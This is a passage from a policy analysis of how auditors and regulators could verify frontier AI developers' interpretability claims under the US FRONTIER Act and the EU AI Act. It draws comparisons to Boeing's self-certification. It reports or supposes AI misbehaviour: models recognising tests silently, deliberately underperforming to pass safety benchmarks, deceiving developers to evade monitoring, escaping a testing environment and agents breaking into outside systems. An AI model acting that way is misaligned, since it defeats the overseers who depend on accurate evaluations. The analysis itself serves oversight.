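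A finding that a model recognises tests without saying so would rarely indicate an imminent catastrophe. It would more likely lead to a recommendation, such as repeating the behavioural tests with that awareness suppressed. The bill doesn't itself penalise a company that openly refuses a recommendation, although the Under Secretary can write rules requiring some corrections. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the IVO model, supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

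An internal measurement could also create a duty to report. Under the bill, critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A company might learn of such deception only from the model's activations. Companies that look inside their models more often would have more to report, which gives them a small reason not to look. An IVO could counter this by treating a lack of internal measurements as a weakness in the company's monitoring.

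### Would "systems" include activations and steering?

To check the 6.5% figure properly, an IVO would need to read activations and run its own steering experiments. The House bill's access clause mentions neither, so the IVO would have to rely on the words "systems" and "all other information reasonably necessary".

A model is a system in the ordinary sense of the word, and its activations are information about how it reached an answer. The company can hardly call this information unnecessary if its own safety case depends on similar measurements. The IVO would have a stronger argument if its licensed plan included steering, because the Under Secretary would already have found that method adequate.

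The company's lawyers could point to the bill's list of things that states may not require for an audit, which includes access to "model weights, training data, source code, evaluation results, or other technical materials". When one clause is specific and another is vague, courts sometimes infer that Congress meant the vague one to cover less. The lawyers could also say that activations don't exist until someone runs the model, and that steering changes the model's operation, so the IVO is asking for an experiment and not for information. This argument seems weaker, because access to a system normally includes being able to use it. But if a court accepted it, states couldn't require that access themselves.

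The bill has a procedure for disputed redactions but none for disputed access, so the company would at first decide what access to give. If it refused access, the IVO could record the refusal in its report or refer it to the attorney general, who could sue for up to $1 million a day. The maximum for a year would be $365 million, about a fifth of annual revenue for a company just above the top threshold but a much smaller share for the biggest companies. By the time a court ruled, the company might have replaced the model.

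An IVO that wants its client to hire it again may prefer to describe limited access in mild terms. The Under Secretary could prevent many disputes over access by naming activations and steering in the minimum requirements for assessments. A sentence in the bill requiring both would be more secure, since a later Under Secretary couldn't remove it.

Even on a narrow reading, the right to records and personnel would be a large improvement on METR's reviews. An IVO could ask for the logs of every evaluation-awareness measurement Anthropic ran, including those it never published. But the bill doesn't require companies to keep such logs. It requires the company and the IVO to keep each assessment report and its supporting materials for five years, which wouldn't preserve unwanted results that a researcher deleted before the IVO arrived. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to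 AI*, Germer (2026) argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and independent verification.

The usefulness of the right to speak to staff also depends on whether staff feel free to answer. The June draft protected whistleblowers, but Parshall finds no such protection in the new bill. Employees could confidentially tell the Under Secretary about a critical incident, but the bill wouldn't stop their employer from dismissing them for it. After OpenAI's dismissals in October, this omission matters more than it did when the sponsors introduced the bill.

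### The company still hires its own IVO

The bill leaves most of the rules on conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary. These rules must require IVOs to disclose their funding and revenue, and must include a check that their leaders and staff are adequately independent of the AI industry. For compliance auditors, the bill itself bans shared financial interests and fees that depend on the result, but it has no equivalent ban for IVOs. The Under Secretary could easily add one to the rules.

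Reasonable arguments support letting companies choose their IVO. The IVO will see valuable secrets, so the company needs to trust it. The company may also know which IVO understands its systems best. If the government assigned IVOs, an official could punish a company by sending it a hostile or incompetent one.

King expects competition to keep standards high, because companies won't want an IVO that is known to be slow or incompetent, or one that charges more. But a company that wants a quick, cheap assessment may not want a rigorous one. In Gujarat, competition for clients pushed the average price of an audit below the cost of doing it properly. The same could happen under the bill, which has no rule against replacing a strict IVO with another licensed one.

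King's stronger argument is that a lenient IVO could lose its licence. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if models the IVO verified fall short of acceptable mitigation, unless the IVO identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company failed to make. Illinois does not license auditors, so it cannot penalize lenient ones this way.

A simple model gives some idea of how well this threat would work. Suppose an IVO has *n* equally valuable clients. If it writes an honest but damaging report, that client leaves. If it writes a lenient one, every client stays, but with probability *q* the government discovers the false pass and revokes the licence, so the IVO loses all *n*. Leniency then costs less on average if

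q·n < 1, or q < 1/n.

An IVO that worked for all five very large companies would have a financial reason to be honest if the government caught more than one false pass in five. If it had only two clients, the government would have to catch more than half. With one client, an IVO would do no worse financially by being lenient than by being honest, even if it was certain to be caught. Real IVOs also care about their reputation, and a critical report won't always lose them a client. Still, the threat of losing a licence works best on an IVO with many clients, and King's competition would divide a handful of companies among several IVOs.

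The Under Secretary can raise *q* by ordering an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" a finding. This is closer to the repeated measurements in Gujarat than to the PCAOB's inspections, which rely mainly on the auditor's files. But the bill doesn't set a minimum number of these assessments or require a different IVO to carry them out. Random checks by another IVO would be much harder for a lenient auditor to prepare for.

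The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would also report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are. The office could use these reports to warn Congress that companies were favouring one lenient IVO, but it couldn't intervene.

### Immunity from lawsuits

If a model assessed by a licensed IVO causes a catastrophe, the House bill protects the IVO from almost all lawsuits over the losses. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct, which plaintiffs would have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence". The bill doesn't extend this immunity to the developer.

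Without some protection from liability, there might be no IVOs. A firm with a few dozen employees couldn't pay for a billion-dollar disaster, and insurers would find it very hard to price the risk. Honest auditors will also make mistakes with tools as uncertain as activation verbalizers, and they might avoid such tools for fear of financial ruin.

But the immunity protects even careless auditors. An IVO that accepted a company's 6.5% figure without checking the error rates would owe the victims nothing if the tests were misleading. The immunity covers only losses from a catastrophe, so a company that lost business after a critical report could still try to sue its IVO. An IVO might therefore face more legal risk from wrongly criticizing a company than from wrongly approving it.

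Congress could cap an IVO's liability at a multiple of its fees. Careless IVOs would still face a penalty, and insurers could price the risk. Congress could also protect IVOs from lawsuits by their clients over findings made in good faith.

### What would happen to state laws

More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the June draft's three-year override of state laws on AI development, according to King. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety but "net-negative as written", because it would override so many state laws.

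The new bill overrides state laws on only three subjects connected with catastrophic risk: what developers disclose, who audits them and which incidents they report. Bullock now calls it the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere. But this narrower override has no expiry date, and Parshall warns that it might remain in force even if a court struck down the federal duties.

It is unclear whether the ban covers existing laws. States could not "adopt or enforce" laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. King reads this as a limit on new state laws, but the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. California's AB 1 would certainly be at risk, because embedded evaluators are third-party auditors. California's register of AI auditors might survive,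 since it regulates auditors, not developers.

ARI objects that the override would begin immediately, while the market for IVOs would take years to develop. Suppose the bill became law on 1 July 2027. Large companies would have until 1 July 2028 to hire a compliance auditor, six months after the first Illinois audits are due. The Under Secretary would have until late December 2027 to write the licensing rules but would face no deadline for issuing a licence. If the first IVO got its licence six months after the deadline for the rules, very large companies would have until mid-2029 to hire one, and the first reports might not arrive until the end of that year.

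AVERI, which also supports the bill, wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. This amendment seems sensible because it would prevent a gap in regulation without leaving companies permanently under two sets of rules.

### Supporters, critics and Anthropic's alternative

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors say they want to protect the public from catastrophic risk and give developers one national standard (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). An OpenAI system had just escaped its testing environment, and one sponsor, Erin Houchin, cites that escape as the kind of incident companies shouldn't keep private.

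The idea of licensed private verifiers is older than the bill. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a writer from Fathom says the group developed the IVO model a decade ago and argues that the public now relies almost entirely on what developers choose to disclose. King cites a similar 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark. Fathom has a stake in the idea's success but says it takes no money from corporations.

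OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the company's first endorsement of a federal requirement for third-party assessment. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company prefers federal rules on assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. An auditor of interpretability claims would want to know whether OpenAI thinks this access should include activations.

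Critics worry about the burden on smaller companies. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* argues that big laboratories already do most of what OpenAI proposes, while a smaller company would have to build a department to comply. This concern is reasonable for reporting rules that apply to everyone, but it applies less to this bill's audits, because a company has to spend at least $1 billion before it needs even a compliance auditor. The White House may be harder to persuade. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that the White House had been sceptical of any strict requirements on companies.

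Anthropic has circulated a different bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the proposal weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws, but the company admitted that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

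One argument for doing without licences is that evaluators could start work without waiting for a new office to approve them, and no official could shut down a critical evaluator for political reasons. The office in the FRONTIER Act would be weak. Parshall describes its head as "an at-will appointee with no budget", and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the many rules the head would have to write.

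But without licences, the government would lose its main sanction against a lenient evaluator and its chance to check an evaluator's methods in advance. Congress could deal with the political risk more directly by giving the Under Secretary a fixed term and a budget, and by letting IVOs appeal to a court before they lose a licence.

### Finding auditors who are competent and independent

Most people who have run interpretability tools on frontier models learned to do it at the companies that IVOs would assess. King sees this as an advantage and expects former engineers from AI companies to help staff the IVOs. They would know which measurements tend to go wrong, but they might also own shares in a developer, have close friends there or hope to return. If the Under Secretary interpreted independence from the AI industry strictly, few qualified people would be eligible, but a loose interpretation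 could let an IVO count as independent when it wasn't.

People can also learn to find mistakes in interpretability methods without working for a developer. AISI's researchers trained the model that marks suspected tests with a section sign, and Devbunova used a small open model to expose a serious flaw in a standard type of probe. Such researchers would still need time inside a frontier company to learn tools that exist nowhere else.

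IVOs might not need many specialists. If auditing each very large company took five interpretability researchers, the country would need about 25. Developers pay these researchers extremely well, so IVOs would have to charge enough to offer competitive salaries, which is difficult if companies choose the cheapest IVO.

An IVO could reduce the conflict by requiring its staff to sell their shares in developers and wait a few years before assessing a former employer. After a two-year wait, however, a specialist's knowledge might be outdated. Former employees could assess other companies in the meantime, although those companies would worry about leaks to a competitor.

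An IVO could also divide the work, with people from the industry designing and running the measurements and someone without industry ties interpreting the results and signing the report. This wouldn't help if the signer couldn't understand the measurements, so the signer needs technical training too. The bill allows IVOs to hire specialist subcontractors, but the subcontractors must follow the same conflict-of-interest rules.

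A shortage of auditors may be easier to fix than a shortage of methods. Commenting on OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that requirements such as third-party audits rely on methods that do not yet exist. The warning is too pessimistic about compliance audits but fair for many interpretability claims, whose error rates are unknown.

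Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary could test for both problems by having every applicant examine models with planted goals. CAISI could build the models. According to King, the June draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI. The new bill gives CAISI no role in licensing, but King still wants Congress to fund it well. Former employees of AI companies couldn't rely on their connections to pass such a test, and researchers from outside the industry could use it to prove their ability. If every applicant failed, the government would know not to license anyone to approve this kind of claim yet.

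## Inspection by a regulator: the European Union's AI Office

The European Union's AI Act lets officials test a model themselves or appoint experts to do it, and the developer cannot veto the experts. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would still hire its own auditor. The EU officials work in the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. They supervise general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Developers of the most advanced ones must assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as large cyberattacks or loss of human control.

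### What the Act lets the Commission do

Officials would normally start with documents. Article 91 lets the Commission demand the records that the Act requires a developer to keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a misleading answer.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. The Office can do this to judge compliance when the documents were not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can ask for access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

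In return, Article 78 requires the officials to protect trade secrets and source code, request only data that is strictly necessary, and delete it once they no longer need it. The deletion rule makes sense for security, but it could prevent anyone from repeating a test years later unless the developer keeps a copy of the weights, prompts and transcripts.

*Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million. The same maximum applies to refusing to provide information or access, although *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a maximum of 1% for those refusals. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict a model or take it off the market.

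In the EU, a developer is liable if it negligently gives the Commission incorrect or incomplete information. California's ban on misleading statements exempts a team that trusted a noisy probe in good faith, but the Commission could ask that team for every version of its measurement and could fine the developer if the team carelessly left some out.

### How deep the access can go

On 20 July 2026, the Commission settled much of what "appropriate technical means" covers in its procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Under these rules, access may include the weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to "inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". It may extend to everything the developer's own employees can use, which is close to the access parity that Apollo Research and AVERI proposed.

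The Commission can also order the developer to turn off any logs of what the evaluators do. This protects the evaluators' prompts without an enclave. However, those logs also help protect the developer against theft, so the Commission would have to take over some of the responsibility for preventing it. The rules require the Commission to check an expert's security arrangements before appointing them.

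The Commission can choose experts from its Scientific Panel, through an open call or by public procurement. It must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the past 12 months. A developer can object to an expert's independence or competence, but the Commission can dismiss the expert on that basis only if the developer proves the objection "manifestly and unequivocally", so a developer would struggle to remove a critical expert by calling them a security risk.

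The rules also allow for mistakes that take a long time to discover. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and steps such as a request for model access restart this period, normally up to a limit of ten years. If someone has kept the model, researchers may by then have much better tools for reading its activations.

### What the AI Office has done so far

The enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties began, and the procedural rules followed on 10 August. An amending law that summer postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems until at least December 2027 but did not change the date for these powers.

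The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the companies.

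In October Virkkunen revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The requests followed incidents in which the companies' AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which draws on a Euronews report, the AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.

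*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes further questions from the Commission in November. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, a question that could easily lead to evidence from inside the models.

All of these are requests for information. Public reports up to late November mention no evaluation under Article 92, so it is unclear how smoothly the deeper access would work. Uuk also summarises an open letter to the European Council in which three civil society groups urge EU leaders to ensure that the requests are followed up with the Act's other powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

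Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes a legal dispute over whether the Act applies to models that escape during testing. The answer could also affect interpretability claims, because developers often take their measurements on early model versions that they never sell.

### What the Code of Practice asks for

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). The European Commission lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon as signatories. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has not signed. Companies that have not signed the Code have to show compliance another way, and Christoph notes that they can expect more requests for information.

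The Code lists a model's ability to know if someone is evaluating it as a possible source of systemic risk. It also requires tests to have "external validity", meaning that the results are a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A signatory that finds unverbalized evaluation awareness in its model therefore has good reason to tell the AI Office. The Code suggests securely giving the AI Office the data, code and methods as one way to show that results are reproducible.

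According to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the final Code also requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models, unless a model is comparably safe to an earlier one or the developer could not find an evaluator despite reasonable efforts. The European think tank interface described mandatory outside assessment as arguably the most contentious measure in the drafting of the Code.

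The first exception could be unreliable for models that recognise tests. To count as comparably safe, a model must score no higher than an accepted model on some quick benchmarks. A model could meet that condition by recognising the tests and deliberately doing badly. It would also have to meet other conditions, including that the developer has no reasonable grounds to think the risk has materially increased, but the developer judges this itself.

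The Code treats an evaluator as independent if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and the developer does not control its conclusions. METR takes no money from AI companies, but its need for continued access could arguably count as operational dependence. The definition also doesn't address whether evaluators can publish their conclusions, so it might allow a veto like the one Anthropic had over METR's review in 2026.

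The Code is less clear about what these evaluators should see. It calls for "adequate" access. The Future of Life Institute's examples are activations, logits (the model's raw scores for each possible next word), gradients, written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards, and it believes developers owe this access to outsiders. A developer might reply that the list describes what its internal evaluators need, and that it owes outsiders only "appropriate" access. According to Charnock and colleagues, the Code does not specify what appropriate access means in practice. It could mean best practice, the state of the art or "more innovative" processes.

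### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, one for each of these standards.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Standard in the Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: prompts and replies, perhaps with written reasoning | Minimal, such as the developer's yes-or-no assurance about conflicting internal results | Best practice | Minor updates and low-risk models |
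| AL2 | Grey-box: some activations, logits, fine-tuning on the evaluator's data | Substantial, such as test methods and sample sizes | State of the art | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: full activations and gradients, and the ability to change internal states | Comprehensive, such as full internal reports and transcripts | More innovative | Step changes in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

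At AL2, an auditor checking Anthropic's 6.5% figure could read a probe and fine-tune models to plant known answers. Steering would require AL3 because it changes internal states. The auditor would also need AL3 to see full internal reports and look for contrary results. At AL1, the auditor could only ask Anthropic whether such results existed and would have to trust its answer.

The proposal also covers how long evaluators have access. The Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week might be enough to repeat a published measurement, but not to train test models and measure the verbalizer's error rates.

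The levels are useful shorthand, but Charnock and colleagues designed them for tests of dangerous capabilities, where reading activations is an extra. If white-box access counts only as "more innovative", a developer could treat it as optional even when its interpretability claim depends entirely on white-box measurements. For such claims, the level of access should depend on how the developer got its result, because a company that steered its model to reach a conclusion has already shown that steering is practical.

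### Could the AI Office order a developer to re-run a probe?

The AI Office could almost certainly check Anthropic's interpretability claims. It could use Article 91 to ask Anthropic for the transcripts, the grading instructions, any estimates of the verbalizer's error rates and a list of the analyses Anthropic ran but did not report. If the answers didn't settle the matter, it could order access under Article 92 and specify the tools and components Anthropic had to provide. Appointed experts could then recompute the 6.5% figure, try a hundred random steering directions and use prompts Anthropic would never see.

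The power to "inspect and modify the system state" describes probing and steering quite well. A lawyer might argue that "system state" means the software around the model and not its activations. But the order can give the experts the same access as employees, so that argument would achieve little where the developer's own staff can read activations. The FRONTIER Act's access clause is much vaguer.

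Anthropic would have better arguments on other points. The activation verbalizer is a separately trained copy of the model, so Anthropic could say that an order for access to Mythos Preview does not cover it. The AI Office could reply that its order can specify tools, and that the experts need this one to check the result. Anthropic could also object that a request for every experiment log goes beyond what is strictly necessary. Officials would then have to explain how unreported measurements could change the conclusion.

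The public might learn very little from an inspection. None of the articles above requires the Commission to publish the results of an evaluation, and the procedural rules prevent it from disclosing business secrets it obtains in enforcement proceedings. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes how the Act is designed to give sensitive information to a narrow audience under confidentiality, while the public gets a summary of the training content.

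If the Commission fined a developer over a false claim, the public would probably hear about it. But the AI Office may well resolve problems in private. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues a "first tool of choice". Suppose the experts found that the true rate of awareness was 20%, and Anthropic privately agreed to change its tests. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the experts had found a problem, confirmed the 6.5%, or never looked.

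In its reviews, METR saw much less than the AI Office can demand, but it told the public which of Anthropic's arguments it accepted and why. The Commission could also publish its conclusions without giving away secrets. In a one-page statement, it could name the model version, describe the experts' access, give their own estimate with its error rates, and say whether that estimate agreed with the developer's. Article 78 protects confidential information, but it would be hard to argue that an official's conclusion about a published number is a trade secret.

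### Government testers without legal powers

The UK and the US have government bodies that test frontier models by agreement with the developers, but neither body can order a company to hand over a model. The UK's AISI is a research organisation within the government, not a regulator. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department.

Some developers have given them useful access anyway. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had let both bodies test its models with and without safeguards, and had shared details of how the safeguards worked. They could also see the scores its safety classifiers gave each exchange, which Charnock and colleagues would count as grey-box access. This access helped the testers find ways round the safeguards, but it is not the same as reading activations or steering the model.

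AISI has people who could do more. Its researchers trained the model that marks suspected tests with a section sign and repeated Anthropic's steering method, but they did both on open models. When they compared two Claude models, they relied on what the models wrote. Its staff could probably check the 6.5% figure if Anthropic let them.

Publication also depends on developers' cooperation, because a tester that published something embarrassing without the developer's agreement might not get access to the next model. In its 2024 description of its approach, AISI promised to publish a selection of its results, leaving out proprietary and security-sensitive material. AISI and its US counterpart published joint reports on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. Their findings have also appeared in system cards, which developers otherwise control.

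CAISI had more freedom when it published a critical report in 2025 on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, because it could download them without the company's permission. But the US commerce secretary promoted the results as evidence of American leadership in AI. Although a government tester doesn't depend on fees from companies, its government may want some companies to do better than others.

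### How Boeing came to check its own aircraft

A regulator like the AI Office does not compete for the developer's business, so it has no commercial reason to be lenient. But the history of the Boeing 737 MAX shows that a conflict of interest can arise in another way.

Two of these airliners crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In each case, a false reading from one sensor set off MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the plane as safe.

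The FAA did not have enough staff to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorised Boeing employees, whom Boeing paid and managed, to approve much of the work on its behalf. Roughly 40 FAA staff oversaw a programme that included about 1,500 of these employees. By the end of the certification, Boeing's employees were handling most of the plans for showing that the plane met the rules.

Boeing first designed its MCAS software for rare high-speed manoeuvres, but during development it extended the software to low speeds and let it move part of the tail about four times as far. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, Boeing did not send the FAA certification documents describing this change. Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers did not.

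The House transportation committee's final report, from September 2020, describes an earlier simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this test, but the committee found that they had not told the agency. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the authorised employees who responded reported undue pressure.

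Delegation can't explain everything that went wrong. After the first crash, the FAA's own analysts, who were not paid by Boeing, estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The FAA let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix, and the public learned of the estimate only at a hearing in December 2019, nine months after the second crash. If the FAA had published the estimate, airlines and passengers could have decided for themselves whether to fly.

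Other official reviews were less critical of delegation. A committee that advised the US transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was sound and that the FAA should keep it. A panel of aviation authorities from several countries stressed that the FAA knew too little about how MCAS worked. On that view, the main fault was that information did not reach the regulator, regardless of who did the checking. Congress kept delegation in its December 2020 reform but gave the FAA more control over which company employees act on its behalf and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with them.

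Unlike Boeing's regulator, the AI Office hasn't given developers' employees the power to approve models on its behalf. But developers still run most of the tests, and the open letter that Uuk summarises complains that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on the companies' own declarations. An AI company could repeat both of Boeing's failures. It might retrain a model after reporting a measurement and not mention that the old probe no longer fits, or a researcher's worrying result might never reach the AI Office. Deep access won't help officials who don't know there is something to look for. The AI Office could ask developers to report every significant change to a model or a measuring tool, as well as the final numbers.

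### Staff, expertise and political pressure

The FAA delegated because it was short of staff, and the AI Office may be too. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The Commission had proposed adding another 38 staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) describes these additional staff as already joining, but Soares describes the budget procedure more specifically. According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

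Assigning five interpretability specialists to each of five companies would require 25 people, about two thirds of the AI Office's present safety team. That team also has to deal with cyberattacks, biological weapons and manipulation.

The office does not have to inspect every developer at once, though, just as Gujarat's re-checkers covered only 20% of the readings. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. It can also call on its Scientific Panel, whose 60 members include people with experience of frontier AI and technical auditing, according to the Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Even one thorough evaluation a year, on a claim that developers could not predict, would give all of them a reason to be careful.

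Expertise is harder to buy, because the people who know a developer's tools best work for the developer. AI Office officials may have to ask those people which layer to read and what a strange result means, much as the FAA relied on Boeing's engineers to explain MCAS. An expert who left a developer 13 months ago might satisfy the Commission's rules but still share the company's assumptions.

The Commission has some ways to reduce this dependence. Its experts can practise on open models, and their right to employee-level access lets them learn a developer's tools by using them. They could begin each evaluation with a model that contains a planted goal, to find out how much they would miss. The AI Office has also launched a confidential channel for whistleblowers, so an engineer worried by OpenAI's dismissals could report a misleading measurement without going through the company. McNeil reports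 that the Commission also reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations.

The AI Office faces political pressure from both outside and inside the EU. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Most of the developers that the AI Office would inspect are American. The Commission also wants Europe to catch up in AI, so it has its own reasons not to scare companies away.

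The law provides some protection against political interference. The AI Office doesn't need the agreement of 27 national regulators to act, and a developer that thinks a fine is politically motivated can challenge it in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. A decision not to inspect a developer is much harder to challenge, because the public may not know that anyone considered an inspection. The Scientific Panel could help, since it can formally alert the AI Office to a systemic risk. If the Commission published a short notice of each alert and its response, people could at least see when officials had received a warning and decided not to inspect.
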